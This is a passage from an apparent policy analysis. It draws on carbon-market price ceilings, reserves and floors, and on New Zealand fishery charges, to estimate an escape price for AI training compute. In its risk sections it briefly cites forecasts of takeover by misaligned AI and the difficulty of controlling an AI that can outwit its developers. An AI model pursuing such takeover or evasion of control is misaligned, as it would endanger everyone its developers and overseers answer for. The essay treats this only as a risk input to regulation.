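| 2015 | $6.00 | 10.0 | $6.02 |
| 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 | $13.00 |
| 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 | $14.88 |
| 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 | $16.00 |
| 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 | $19.76 |
| 2026 | $18.22 | 7.8 | $24.99 |

Companies bought from the reserve in seven of thirteen years. In five of those years they emptied it, each time in a single auction.

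The buyers didn't need the permits to cover their emissions in 2014 and 2015, because at the end of 2013 they held a surplus of 140 million, far more than a year's supply. They evidently expected permits to become more valuable, and the reserve let them stock up at $4 and $6. The states later took the permits back in effect, by counting the whole surplus, including the 15 million from the reserve, and reducing the supply for 2021 to 2025 by about 19 million a year at first. This correction took several years, but a delay of that length does little damage for carbon.

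The recent sales reflect a real shortage. In 2025 power plants emitted roughly 86 million tons, but the reduced cap provided only 66.6 million permits. Companies covered the gap with permits from the reserve and permits they had saved. In March 2026 they bought the year's entire reserve, and the price still ended almost $7 above the escape price (RGGI, *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report*, 2026).

After that, nothing limited the price until the next year's reserve. The price rose so fast in the spring that the states announced on 8 May that they were watching the market. *RGGI Market Update July 2026*, by Xpansiv (2026), a company that runs exchanges for such permits, reports that traders feared intervention and the price fell to $37. The price climbed to about $45 after traders concluded that the states could do very little about 2026 prices. The June auction cleared at $35, with no reserve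 permits for sale (RGGI, 2026). Many of the market's supporters were relieved because they had expected worse, according to *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* (Aton, 2026). In September the price was $37.65, and the auction raised more than $1 billion for the first time (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion for investments*).

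This is the best available test of a limited reserve, and the states passed it, at least for 2026. They didn't create emergency permits even when the price reached twice the escape price. Virginia rejoined in July and brought about 1.1 million reserve permits and 11.5 million ordinary ones, but its power plants need permits too.

The rules for 2027 are less strict than they look. In July 2025, before the steepest part of the price rise, the states agreed to lower the cap from 78.5 million permits in 2026 to 69.8 million in 2027. They also agreed to enlarge the reserve to as much as 23.5 million permits, some at $19.50 and the rest at $29.25. The September price was above both levels. If it stays there, companies will buy the whole reserve, and the total supply will rise from about 86.3 million permits in 2026 to 93.3 million in 2027 (excluding Virginia in both years). The real limit will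 be higher only at first, because the cap is due to fall to 9 million by 2037. If the reserve stayed at 23.5 million until then, it would be more than twice the size of the cap.

Courtin (2026), in *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, fairly describes the new rules as a tightening over the whole period. New York finalised its version in August 2026, ahead of the other states. After the June auction, the states said they would consider further measures to keep electricity affordable. It is too early to tell whether those measures will loosen the limit again.

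A state that dislikes the price can also leave the market. New Jersey left after 2011 and returned in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021, left at the end of 2023 and later came back. The cap shrank when a state left and grew when one joined, so the remaining states kept their limit while the departing state's power plants had none.

### Floors in the north-east and California

RGGI's price floor mattered most in its early years. Its designers set a minimum auction price of just under $2 to discourage bidders from colluding (Acworth, Schambil and Bernstein, 2020, *Market Stability Mechanisms in Emissions Trading Systems*). Demand was much weaker than planned, and permits sold at the minimum from June 2010 to December 2012. The price in private trading didn't fall below it. But the floor alone didn't remove the surplus of permits, so the states had to cut the cap from 2014 onwards.

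In 2021 RGGI added an emissions containment reserve. An ordinary reserve adds permits when prices are high, but under this one participating states would permanently withhold up to 10 per cent of their permits if the auction price fell below a trigger. The trigger started at $6 and reached $8.41 in 2026. Prices never came near it, so the states never withheld any permits. A higher minimum auction price will replace the reserve from 2027.

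California has relied on its price floor more than on its price ceiling. Acworth and colleagues report that all the 2016 auctions it held with Québec, and the first one of 2017, left some permits unsold and cleared at the floor. Lawsuits had cast doubt on whether the programme was legal and would continue after 2020, and permits briefly traded slightly below the floor. The price recovered once those doubts were settled. In February 2026, the auction again cleared at exactly the floor.

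To limit high prices, California began in 2013 with a reserve of permits in three blocks, priced at $40, $45 and $50. Companies bought nothing from it. For 2021 the state replaced the three blocks with two and added a price ceiling of $65, which rises each year by 5 per cent plus inflation and is now a little over $100. If the price reaches the ceiling and the reserve is empty, the state has to sell companies as many extra permits as they need to comply. It must spend the money on cutting emissions elsewhere by at least one ton for each permit sold.

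No company has ever paid the ceiling price, so nobody knows whether the state could find enough emissions cuts to buy, or would want to. For compute, a duty to offset the extra permits, like borrowing from later years, couldn't undo the training of a dangerous model.

### Europe's surplus rule

The European Union's main carbon market adjusts its supply according to the number of spare permits instead of the price. Since 2019, the EU has withheld permits from the next auctions when companies hold more than 833 million spare permits. For most of that time, it has withheld 24 per cent of the surplus. If companies hold fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million. Burtraw and colleagues note that since 2023 the EU has also cancelled some of the permits it withholds. At the start of that year it cancelled 2.5 billion, equal to about two years' emissions. The price rose from around €5 in mid-2017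 to briefly pass €100 in February 2023.

These were large, deliberate cuts in supply, and governments kept to them through a severe energy crisis, though they changed the timetable. In 2022 they agreed to raise €20 billion towards replacing Russian gas by selling permits sooner than planned, some of them from later years' auctions. The early sales did not change the total number of permits over the decade, but they loosened the cap in the years when it caused the most hardship.

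A second European market, for heating and road fuels, will have a price trigger. If permits cost more than €45 in 2020 prices for two months running, the EU will release 20 million from a reserve, about 2 per cent of a year's cap. A release that small might calm a brief spike, but it could not hold down a price that stayed intolerable to households for a year. Politicians were already nervous about the price when they postponed the market's start from 2027 to 2028, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed releasing more permits at the trigger.

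### New Zealand's ceiling, reserve and floor

New Zealand first tried an open ceiling and later a limited reserve. From 2009, a company could buy any number of permits from the government at NZ$25 each, as long as it used them immediately. *A Guide to the New Zealand Emissions Trading System* (2026), from the economic research institute Motu, explains that between 2010 and 2016 most companies owed only one permit for every two tons of emissions, which made the effective ceiling NZ$12.50 a ton. Cheap foreign permits kept the market price well below the ceiling, and in February 2013 a permit sold for NZ$1.45. After New Zealand stopped accepting foreign permits in 2015, the price climbed towards the ceiling and more companies paid the ceiling price.

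New Zealand raised its price ceiling to NZ$35 for 2020 emissions and abolished it for later ones. By the end of 2020, permits were trading at NZ$37.55. A company that already held permits could therefore pay NZ$35 to cover a ton it had emitted and keep a permit that was worth more. Companies had to use the extra permits sold at the ceiling price immediately, but they could still save the ones they already held.

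In 2021 the government began auctions, with a reserve of 7 million permits at an escape price of NZ$50. Bell Gully's *NZ ETS cost containment reserve trigger price set to rise materially* explains that in August the government decided to double the escape price by 2026, starting with a rise to NZ$70 in 2022. The market price passed NZ$50 for the first time on that news, Carbon News reported. In September companies bought all 7 million reserve permits in one auction at NZ$53.85. Salant's work on stockpiles predicts a run in this situation. In January 2022 the climate minister said that later auctions might shrink to make up for the extra permits, according to Carbon News.

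By November 2022 the market price was NZ$88.50, and a dispute over the escape price followed. The country's independent Climate Change Commission had advised much higher escape prices, but the government chose lower ones and campaigners took it to court. Motu reports that the High Court ordered the minister to reconsider because the settings had not met the legal requirements for matching them to the country's emissions targets. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), the revised settings doubled the 2024 floor to NZ$64 and raised the lowest escape price to at least NZ$184. In this case, a law with clear criteria, an independent adviser and a court did more to keep the limit tight than the government's resolve did.

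Since then the problem has been low prices. Companies bought nothing at 11 of the 21 auctions between March 2021 and March 2026, and nobody bid at seven of the last eight. Interest.co.nz's *NZ ETS Carbon Auctions 2025* (2025) shows that permits were trading at NZ$41.70 in December 2025, when the two escape prices were NZ$193 and NZ$242. The auction floor for 2026 is NZ$71.

New Zealand's auction price floor can't hold up the market price because companies don't need to buy at auction. The Climate Change Commission's *Advice on NZ ETS unit limits and price control settings for 2027–2031* (2026) reports almost 136 million permits in private accounts at the end of 2025, about four times the yearly emissions of the sectors that must surrender them. The floor still affects supply somewhat. After the last auction of 2025, the government permanently withdrew 6 million unsold permits and 7.1 million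 from the reserve, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*.

Doubt about the rules also seems to have pushed the price down. In May 2024 the government opened a consultation that discussed lowering the floor, and the price fell 19 per cent in 12 days. In August the government decided to keep the floor and the reserve unchanged, hoping to restore confidence (Scoop's *Updated Settings To Restore ETS Market Confidence*). The Climate Change Commission still blamed low confidence for much of the price weakness in 2026.

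The commission also warned that permits might run short between 2028 and 2030. The first escape price will be NZ$213 in 2027, about five times the permit price at the end of 2025, so the reserve would not help in an ordinary shortage. The commission suggested that a cheaper block of reserve permits could fill the gap. In August 2026 the minister proposed leaving auction volumes for 2027 to 2030 unchanged, according to the Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport's *2026 Emissions Trading Scheme limits and price control settings for units* (2026).

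### An escape price on fish

New Zealand's fisheries are in one respect closer to the AI problem than any carbon market is, because a fish stock can collapse. Since 1986 the government has set a yearly catch limit for each stock and let fishing companies trade shares of it. A company that lands more than its share can either buy unused catch rights from another company or pay the government a charge, called the deemed value, on each extra kilogram. For most stocks it can pay this charge on any amount of extra catch, so the deemed value acts as a price ceiling.

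The charge exists because a crew can't choose exactly what it catches. If landing extra fish were a serious offence, the crew would throw them overboard dead, and nobody would count them. Suppose a kilogram sells for NZ$5 at the dock and costs NZ$2 to catch. With a deemed value of NZ$1, a crew makes NZ$2 on every kilogram over its limit, so it will try to catch more. With a deemed value of NZ$6, a crew that has caught the fish by accident will dump them. With a deemed value between NZ$3 and NZ$5, the crew loses money by catching extra fish on purpose but still does better to land what it has already caught.

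Officials have to find that range for hundreds of stocks while fish prices and fuel costs change. When they set the deemed value too low, boats could profitably land more than the limit and pay the charge. Officials could only partly detect this from the price of catch rights, because no one would pay more for a right than the deemed value. A price equal to the deemed value shows that the fish are worth at least that much to the fleet, but not how much more.

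*Catch-quota balancing in multispecies individual fishing quotas* (Sanchirico, Holland and colleagues, 2006) compared New Zealand's system with others that let boats exceed their quotas. It found that this flexibility had not generally led to serious overfishing where governments combined it with the right incentives and limits on its use. That is moderately encouraging for escape prices, though fisheries officials could see the landings and raise the charge the next season.

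New Zealand's current rules, most of which took effect in 2001, require the minister to set deemed values that encourage companies to hold enough catch rights. Under the standard schedule, the rate rises with a company's excess catch, reaching double the basic rate for a company that lands more than twice its entitlement. A company that doesn't pay can lose its fishing permit. For certain stocks, the government can also set a threshold beyond which a company must stop fishing in the area. This system looks much like Calero's proposal for AI companies, with a rising price for a moderate excess and a prohibition above it.

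But the main reason for tolerating the excess doesn't apply to compute. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts and can stop the run at any point, so it has no equivalent of an accidental catch over quota. The danger of dumping does carry over, because hidden runs are worse than declared ones, and a very high charge, like a firm cap, gives companies a reason to hide compute.

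### What a compute regulator could copy

Price floors have a good record where the government is the main source of permits. They held in the north-eastern US and very nearly held in California, but failed in New Zealand, where companies had saved up years' worth of permits. If compute permits expired at the end of each year, as they probably should for safety reasons, companies could not stockpile them. This would make a minimum auction price much more likely to hold, provided the government didn't give away too many permits.

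Reserves have a worse record at holding prices down, but that may not be an objection for compute. RGGI's reserve and New Zealand's both sold out in single auctions, in some cases to companies that were only stocking up on allowances. A regulator who adds a reserve should expect companies to buy all of it. The events of 2026 suggest that a government can then tolerate a period of high prices, but will be tempted to make the next reserve much larger.

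The escape price needs regular review. RGGI's escape price rose 7 per cent a year, from $14.88 in 2023 to $18.22 in 2026, while the auction price rose from an average of $13.58 to $37.65. An escape price that starts near the market price can soon be so far below it that companies treat the reserve as part of the ordinary supply. Demand for compute has been growing much faster than demand for carbon permits, so this could happen in one year instead of three.

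News about possible rule changes moves permit prices before supply changes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to identify state laws on carbon emissions, and RGGI permits fell from $23 to $16.50, then recovered over the following weeks. An AI company deciding whether to build a data centre would watch for similar signals and would have far more money at stake than most power companies. New Zealand's law guards against sudden changes by requiring the government to set the rules five years ahead. The government can change the rules for the next two years only in special circumstances, such as when the market has reached the floor or the reserve. For compute, two years may be too long to wait if algorithms improve quickly. A compute law could let officials tighten the cap at short notice but make them wait to loosen it.

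Burtraw and colleagues credit adjustable supply with helping the markets in California and the north-east survive. That seems plausible, and RECLAIM shows what can happen without it. But each of these markets has also had regular reviews, which let politicians tighten or loosen the system openly, and nobody can separate the effect of the automatic rules from that of the reviews.

### Where compute differs

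The carbon markets with long records have many buyers. RGGI's June 2026 auction had 55 bidders, and the largest company accounted for 17 per cent of expected demand. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Bids in that auction scored 523, and the monitor found no evidence of collusion. Four AI companies of equal size would score 2,500. Denmark's carbon market is the closest match because two companies held most of its permits, but its charge was too low for them to gain much by manipulating the market.

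A compute regulator would also have no price history. RGGI's first escape price came after more than five years of auctions, and California could study other carbon markets before it chose its escape price. Even so, RGGI's first escape price of $4 is about a ninth of what its permits cost now, and RECLAIM's permits became ten times as expensive in a single year.

Most of the mistakes in these markets were reversible. The north-eastern states sold 15 million permits too cheaply and later reduced the supply to match. Fisheries officials can usually let a stock recover if they notice the overfishing in time. This makes it hard to infer how a government would behave if it believed a few extra units could cause a permanent disaster. It might hold a firm cap more stubbornly than the regulators in Los Angeles did, or give way sooner if the danger was disputed and the cost was obvious.

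Carbon markets also let emitters hand over permits long after they emit, which is reasonable when harm depends on total emissions. In each three-year period, RGGI's power plants hand over half of the permits they owe after each of the first two years and the rest after the third. A plant can emit well over its permit holdings for months and get the missing permits later. A regulator worried about a single training run can't wait that long, and none of these markets has ever had to prevent a specific ton of carbon from being emitted.

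## How high an escape price on compute would have to be

A price ceiling is safe only if the escape price is at least as high as the expected harm from the extra compute. Most proposed escape prices for carbon were tens of dollars a ton, which companies could afford. For compute, a fairly moderate estimate of the risk gives an escape price dozens of times higher than the cost of the compute.

### The rule

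Suppose each extra unit of compute adds a probability Δp to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost L, and also does ordinary harm h, such as raising electricity bills near a data centre. To keep companies from buying units that do more harm than they are worth, the regulator needs:

escape price ≥ Δp × L + h

This is the usual rule for taxing pollution, applied to a risk. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) traces it to a 1920 principle that a corrective tax should equal the harm one more unit does to other people. The rule gives a minimum because companies may buy many units under an open ceiling. If each unit is more dangerous than the one before, the price has to match the harm from the last unit sold.

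Suppose, for illustration, that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP adds a one in 100,000 chance of a loss valued at $1,000 trillion. The part of the price that covers catastrophic risk is then 0.00001 × $1,000 trillion, or $10 billion. That loss is about eight years of world output, or $125,000 for each person alive, which is low for a catastrophe that kills everyone. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million for each of 8 billion people, this part of the price would be $800 billion.

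At this level of risk, ordinary local harm has little effect on the price. The electricity for such a run probably costs a few tens of millions of dollars at most, so local harm equal to the whole electricity bill would add less than 1 per cent to the price.

The price moves in proportion to both inputs:

| Added chance of catastrophe | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $1,000 trillion | Loss of $10,000 trillion |
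|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

If the loss has no upper limit, as in Weitzman's theorem, the rule gives no finite price.

### How disagreement about risk affects the price

Nobody can observe the risk that a single run adds. A regulator could instead derive the risk per FLOP by dividing an estimate of the total risk from AI by the compute that developers will use before the danger has passed. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent, spread evenly over 10³⁰ FLOP. That much compute is enough for 10,000 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so each run adds a risk of one in 100,000.

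Estimates of the total risk vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, a forecasting group's estimate of 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 per cent for development at full speed. Spreading these risks over the same 10³⁰ FLOP gives prices from $5 billion to $75 billion a run. The estimates cover different events and periods, so the forecasters may disagree less than they appear to.

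The total compute used during the dangerous period, which is the amount to divide by, is even less certain. With a total risk of 10 per cent, the price is $1 trillion a run if that total is 10²⁸ FLOP, but $100 million if it is 10³² FLOP.

A regulator faced with conflicting estimates should average the probabilities, which gives the higher ones a lot of influence. Suppose half of its advisers think a run adds a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and the other half think one in a million. The average is about one in 20,000, five times the one in 100,000 that might look like a natural compromise, and it gives a price of about $50 billion. Even if only one adviser in ten held the more pessimistic view, the price would be $11 billion. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to get the most worried advisers removed.

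Albrecht thinks it is unclear even whether compute should be taxed or subsidised. Training models may help other companies learn, and new technology often benefits industries its developers never anticipated. Those benefits should be subtracted from the escape price, and if they are large enough, the government should subsidise compute. Only benefits worth dozens of times the run's cost would cancel a $10 billion charge. But if a run adds only a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe, the charge is $100 million, and ordinary benefits could outweigh it. Albrecht also complains that people can use arguments of this kind to justify any tax by asserting that AI is wonderful or deadly. The table above partly supports this complaint, since its prices range from $100 million to $1 trillion.

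### What developers spend

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for the cost of a training run:

cost = FLOP × price per chip-hour / (chip speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600)

If a chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a typical run uses 15 to 35 per cent of that speed, and the chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, then a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. The $10 billion escape price is 18 to 83 times that cost, or roughly $90 per chip-hour.

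Larger training runs don't necessarily cost proportionally more, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts cost data from the research organisation Epoch AI, showing that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of it. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. An escape price that applied only to large final runs would therefore exempt most research compute.

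Total spending on compute has grown quickly. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). These totals include the cost of serving customers, and companies rarely disclose how much goes to research.

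If OpenAI used half of its $50 billion for research, that would pay for about 10²⁸ FLOP at the middle of Denain and Wu's cost range. If a company-level cap were set at that amount and permits cost $10 billion per 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI would have to pay $100 billion to exceed the cap by a tenth. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's revenue in October at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Anthropic's was $16.95 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Neither company could pay for the permits out of a year's revenue, but both could probably afford enough permits for a single run.

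### At what price a leading developer would stop

Current revenue doesn't limit what these companies can spend. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute, and it has made $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Investors have so far been willing to fund compute well ahead of profits. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers' use of its models, so it needs much of this compute to earn money. Its spending therefore doesn't show that it would pay dozens of times the normal price for compute to do research.

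How much a developer would pay for extra compute depends mainly on how much it improves the developer's chance of winning. Gan models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. One company wins a commercial prize, and finishing that period a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning over that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of the companies would wipe out the gains of all three.

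Gan's equations imply that arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent of what a company expects to gain, before subtracting the added danger to itself. For a company that expects to gain $500 billion, that is almost $14 billion. The company would therefore pay $10 billion for a run that saved a month, but not for one that saved two weeks. If all three companies bought runs that saved a month, none would gain a lead, and each would have paid $10 billion to keep up.

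This result depends heavily on the assumed danger. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the companies go at full speed. If it is 25 per cent, a month is worth less than 0.6 per cent of the expected gain, or under $3 billion, and the company would refuse to pay $10 billion. The value falls because Gan adjusts the strength of the competition until each company chooses to put half of its compute into research, and weaker competition is enough to explain that choice when the race is less dangerous. The model therefore can't show what a month is worth, but it shows that $10 billion could easily be too little.

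Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, give a simple condition for when a company should stop. It keeps advancing while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the rate at which disaster might strike. Their model has no charge for compute, but it is easy to add one:

keep going if g > λ + c / W

Here g is the monthly proportional gain in profit, λ is the monthly risk of disaster, c is the monthly charge and W is the value of the company. If g is 3 per cent and λ is 1 per cent, a company worth $500 billion stops when the charge passes $10 billion a month, and one worth $2 trillion stops when it passes $40 billion.

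Some developers might pay any escape price they could afford. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors in a race to human-level AI undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

### How demand responds to price

There seems to be no published estimate of how much less compute AI companies would use if it cost more. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. Adding a $10 billion charge to a run that costs $250 million makes it 41 times as expensive. With a constant elasticity of 1, companies would then buy about 2 per cent as much compute as before, compared with 16 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and 48 per cent if it is 0.2. No one has seen a price rise of this size, so even a good estimate from smaller changes might not apply.

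The available evidence comes from falling prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute is getting much cheaper, but use is growing so fast that total spending keeps rising. An elasticity above 1 would make a high escape price very effective, but rising spending is not enough to establish one, because models have also become more useful, which would have increased demand even if prices had stayed the same. Nobody has separated this effect from the effect of lower prices.

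Axios also reports that the industry can't buy enough compute to meet demand. During a shortage, a modest charge might not reduce use at all. Suppose there are only enough chips for 100 companies, and the hundredth-highest bidder would pay $5 an hour. If the government adds a charge of $1 an hour, the chips' owners keep $4 instead of $5, but they will still rent out every chip as long as $4 covers their running costs.

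A charge in one country would reduce compute use more there than worldwide. Albrecht expects an American compute tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. At $10 billion a run, moving a single run abroad could save a company enough to pay for a substantial data centre there.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Even if a higher price reduces the use of compute, it may not reduce the danger, because companies also need compute for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this problem in a model of a race. Each company buys compute at the same price and divides it between performance and safety. Performance P and safety S are:

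P = B × (performance compute)^β

S = A × (safety compute)^α / P^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is S / (1 + S). In the main version, any company can cause a disaster, which takes the prize from the winner and imposes a loss on everyone.

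Jensen and colleagues find that, when the companies are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if:

θ > α / β

Suppose a company quadruples both its performance compute and its safety compute, and α and β are both 0.5. Performance doubles. If θ is 1.5, the extra performance makes safety so much harder that S falls by 29 per cent, despite the extra safety research. If the company's chance of avoiding disaster was 80 per cent, it falls to 74 per cent. A higher compute price would raise that chance. If θ is 0.5, the extra safety research more than makes up for the extra performance, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 85 per cent, so a higher compute price would make disaster more likely.

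People who fear a catastrophe mostly expect safety to get much harder as AI becomes more capable, which would mean θ is high. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but making a chatbot harmless is very different from controlling an AI that can outwit its developers.

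Charging companies different prices has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy to one company can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by narrowing the gap between the companies or by leading a company that has fallen behind to neglect safety. Favouring the more safety-conscious company doesn't reliably help either, unless its rival thinks safety is extremely easy.

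Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general. The model also assumes that companies can't enter or leave the race, but a charge as high as $10 billion might drive out all but the richest. With fewer rivals, the remaining companies would be under less pressure to neglect safety, but they would also have more power over the permit market.

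The simplest way to avoid discouraging safety research is not to charge for it, but companies would then be tempted to label other work as safety research. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising and that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

Later models of AI races concentrate on speed. In Gan's model, making safety research more productive leads companies to race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent if all three companies slow to the pace that would be best for them together, but only to 57 per cent if just one does. An escape price that only one company or country had to pay would probably have a similarly limited effect.

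Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two companies will always race if the danger is low and will hold back if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. The model treats development as free, so it doesn't directly test an escape price. But a price might be most useful in the middle range, where a modest cost could make restraint the better choice for both.

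### Why a fixed price becomes less effective

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company needs a third as much compute each year to get the same result, and pays a third as much in escape charges. Each FLOP also becomes more dangerous, so the rule requires a higher price. If danger rises in line with what a FLOP can do, a price of $10 billion per 10²⁶ FLOP changes as follows:

| Years since the price was set | Charge for the original level of capability at a fixed price | Price per 10²⁶ FLOP needed to keep up |
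|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $3.3 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $90 billion |
| 3 | $0.4 billion | $270 billion |

At the sixtyfold rate in the highest estimates, the price would have to reach $600 billion after one year.

Better hardware can have the same effect if the regulator counts only FLOP. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need memory and chips that exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute capacity could therefore support about 77 per cent more agent work than a year earlier.

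Companies are also getting richer. A $10 billion charge would have taken about 60 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget in 2025, but only 20 per cent in 2026. If the budget tripled again, the charge would take 7 per cent. Mowshowitz similarly argues that, because compute is rapidly getting cheaper, a tax on the use of language models causes only a short delay unless it makes up most of the cost.

Under the rule, greater wealth alone does not justify a higher escape price, because a run's expected harm, say $10 billion, is the same whoever buys it. But richer companies will buy more runs, and if each run is more dangerous than the last, the price has to rise with the number of runs. A regulator that wants to hold compute at a particular level also has to raise the price as companies become willing to pay more, so it is in effect enforcing a cap.

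### Ways to update the price

The simplest way is to announce a schedule, such as tripling the price every year. Companies would know the price years ahead, which matters to anyone planning a data centre. But the schedule could be badly wrong. If algorithms improved sixtyfold in the first year, the price would be $30 billion when it should be $600 billion.

A formula could instead follow measured progress:

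new price = old price × (capability per FLOP now / capability per FLOP at the last update)

Companies would then know the rule but not the future price. They would also know more about algorithmic progress than the regulator, and have a reason to hide it. An index based on released models would miss improvements that companies were using only internally. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals' internal capabilities stay hidden for longer, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The same delay would keep the escape price too low just when a company was pulling ahead. A formula also can't account for new evidence about how dangerous a capability is.

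Scheduled reviews allow the price to be updated using such evidence, and companies know the price won't change between reviews. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a price set at an annual review will be only a third of the right level by the end of the year. With quarterly reviews, it will still be about three-quarters of the right level by the next review. But frequent reviews give companies less time to plan and more occasions to lobby. Making permits expire on the review date would discourage companies from rushing to buy at the old price, but they would have to finish their runs by then or pay the new price for the remaining compute.

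An emergency power to change the price immediately would let the regulator respond to sudden discoveries. Suppose a test shows that a kind of training is ten times as dangerous as everyone thought, and the regulator raises the price from $10 billion to $100 billion. If the increase applies only to new permits, a company that has already paid can finish a run that now looks far too dangerous. If it also applies to runs under way, companies can never be sure what a run will cost, and the ceiling no longer protects them from very high costs. The regulator could instead stop the run and refund the unused permits, though the company would still lose what it had spent on chips and electricity. A time limit, such as the thirty days in MIRI's draft treaty, would make the emergency power harder to abuse.

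These methods can work together. A formula could account for ordinary progress in algorithms, yearly reviews could revise the estimates of risk, and officials could use an emergency power to suspend sales of extra permits. In an emergency, suspending sales is easier than raising the price because officials don't first have to agree on a new estimate of the risk.
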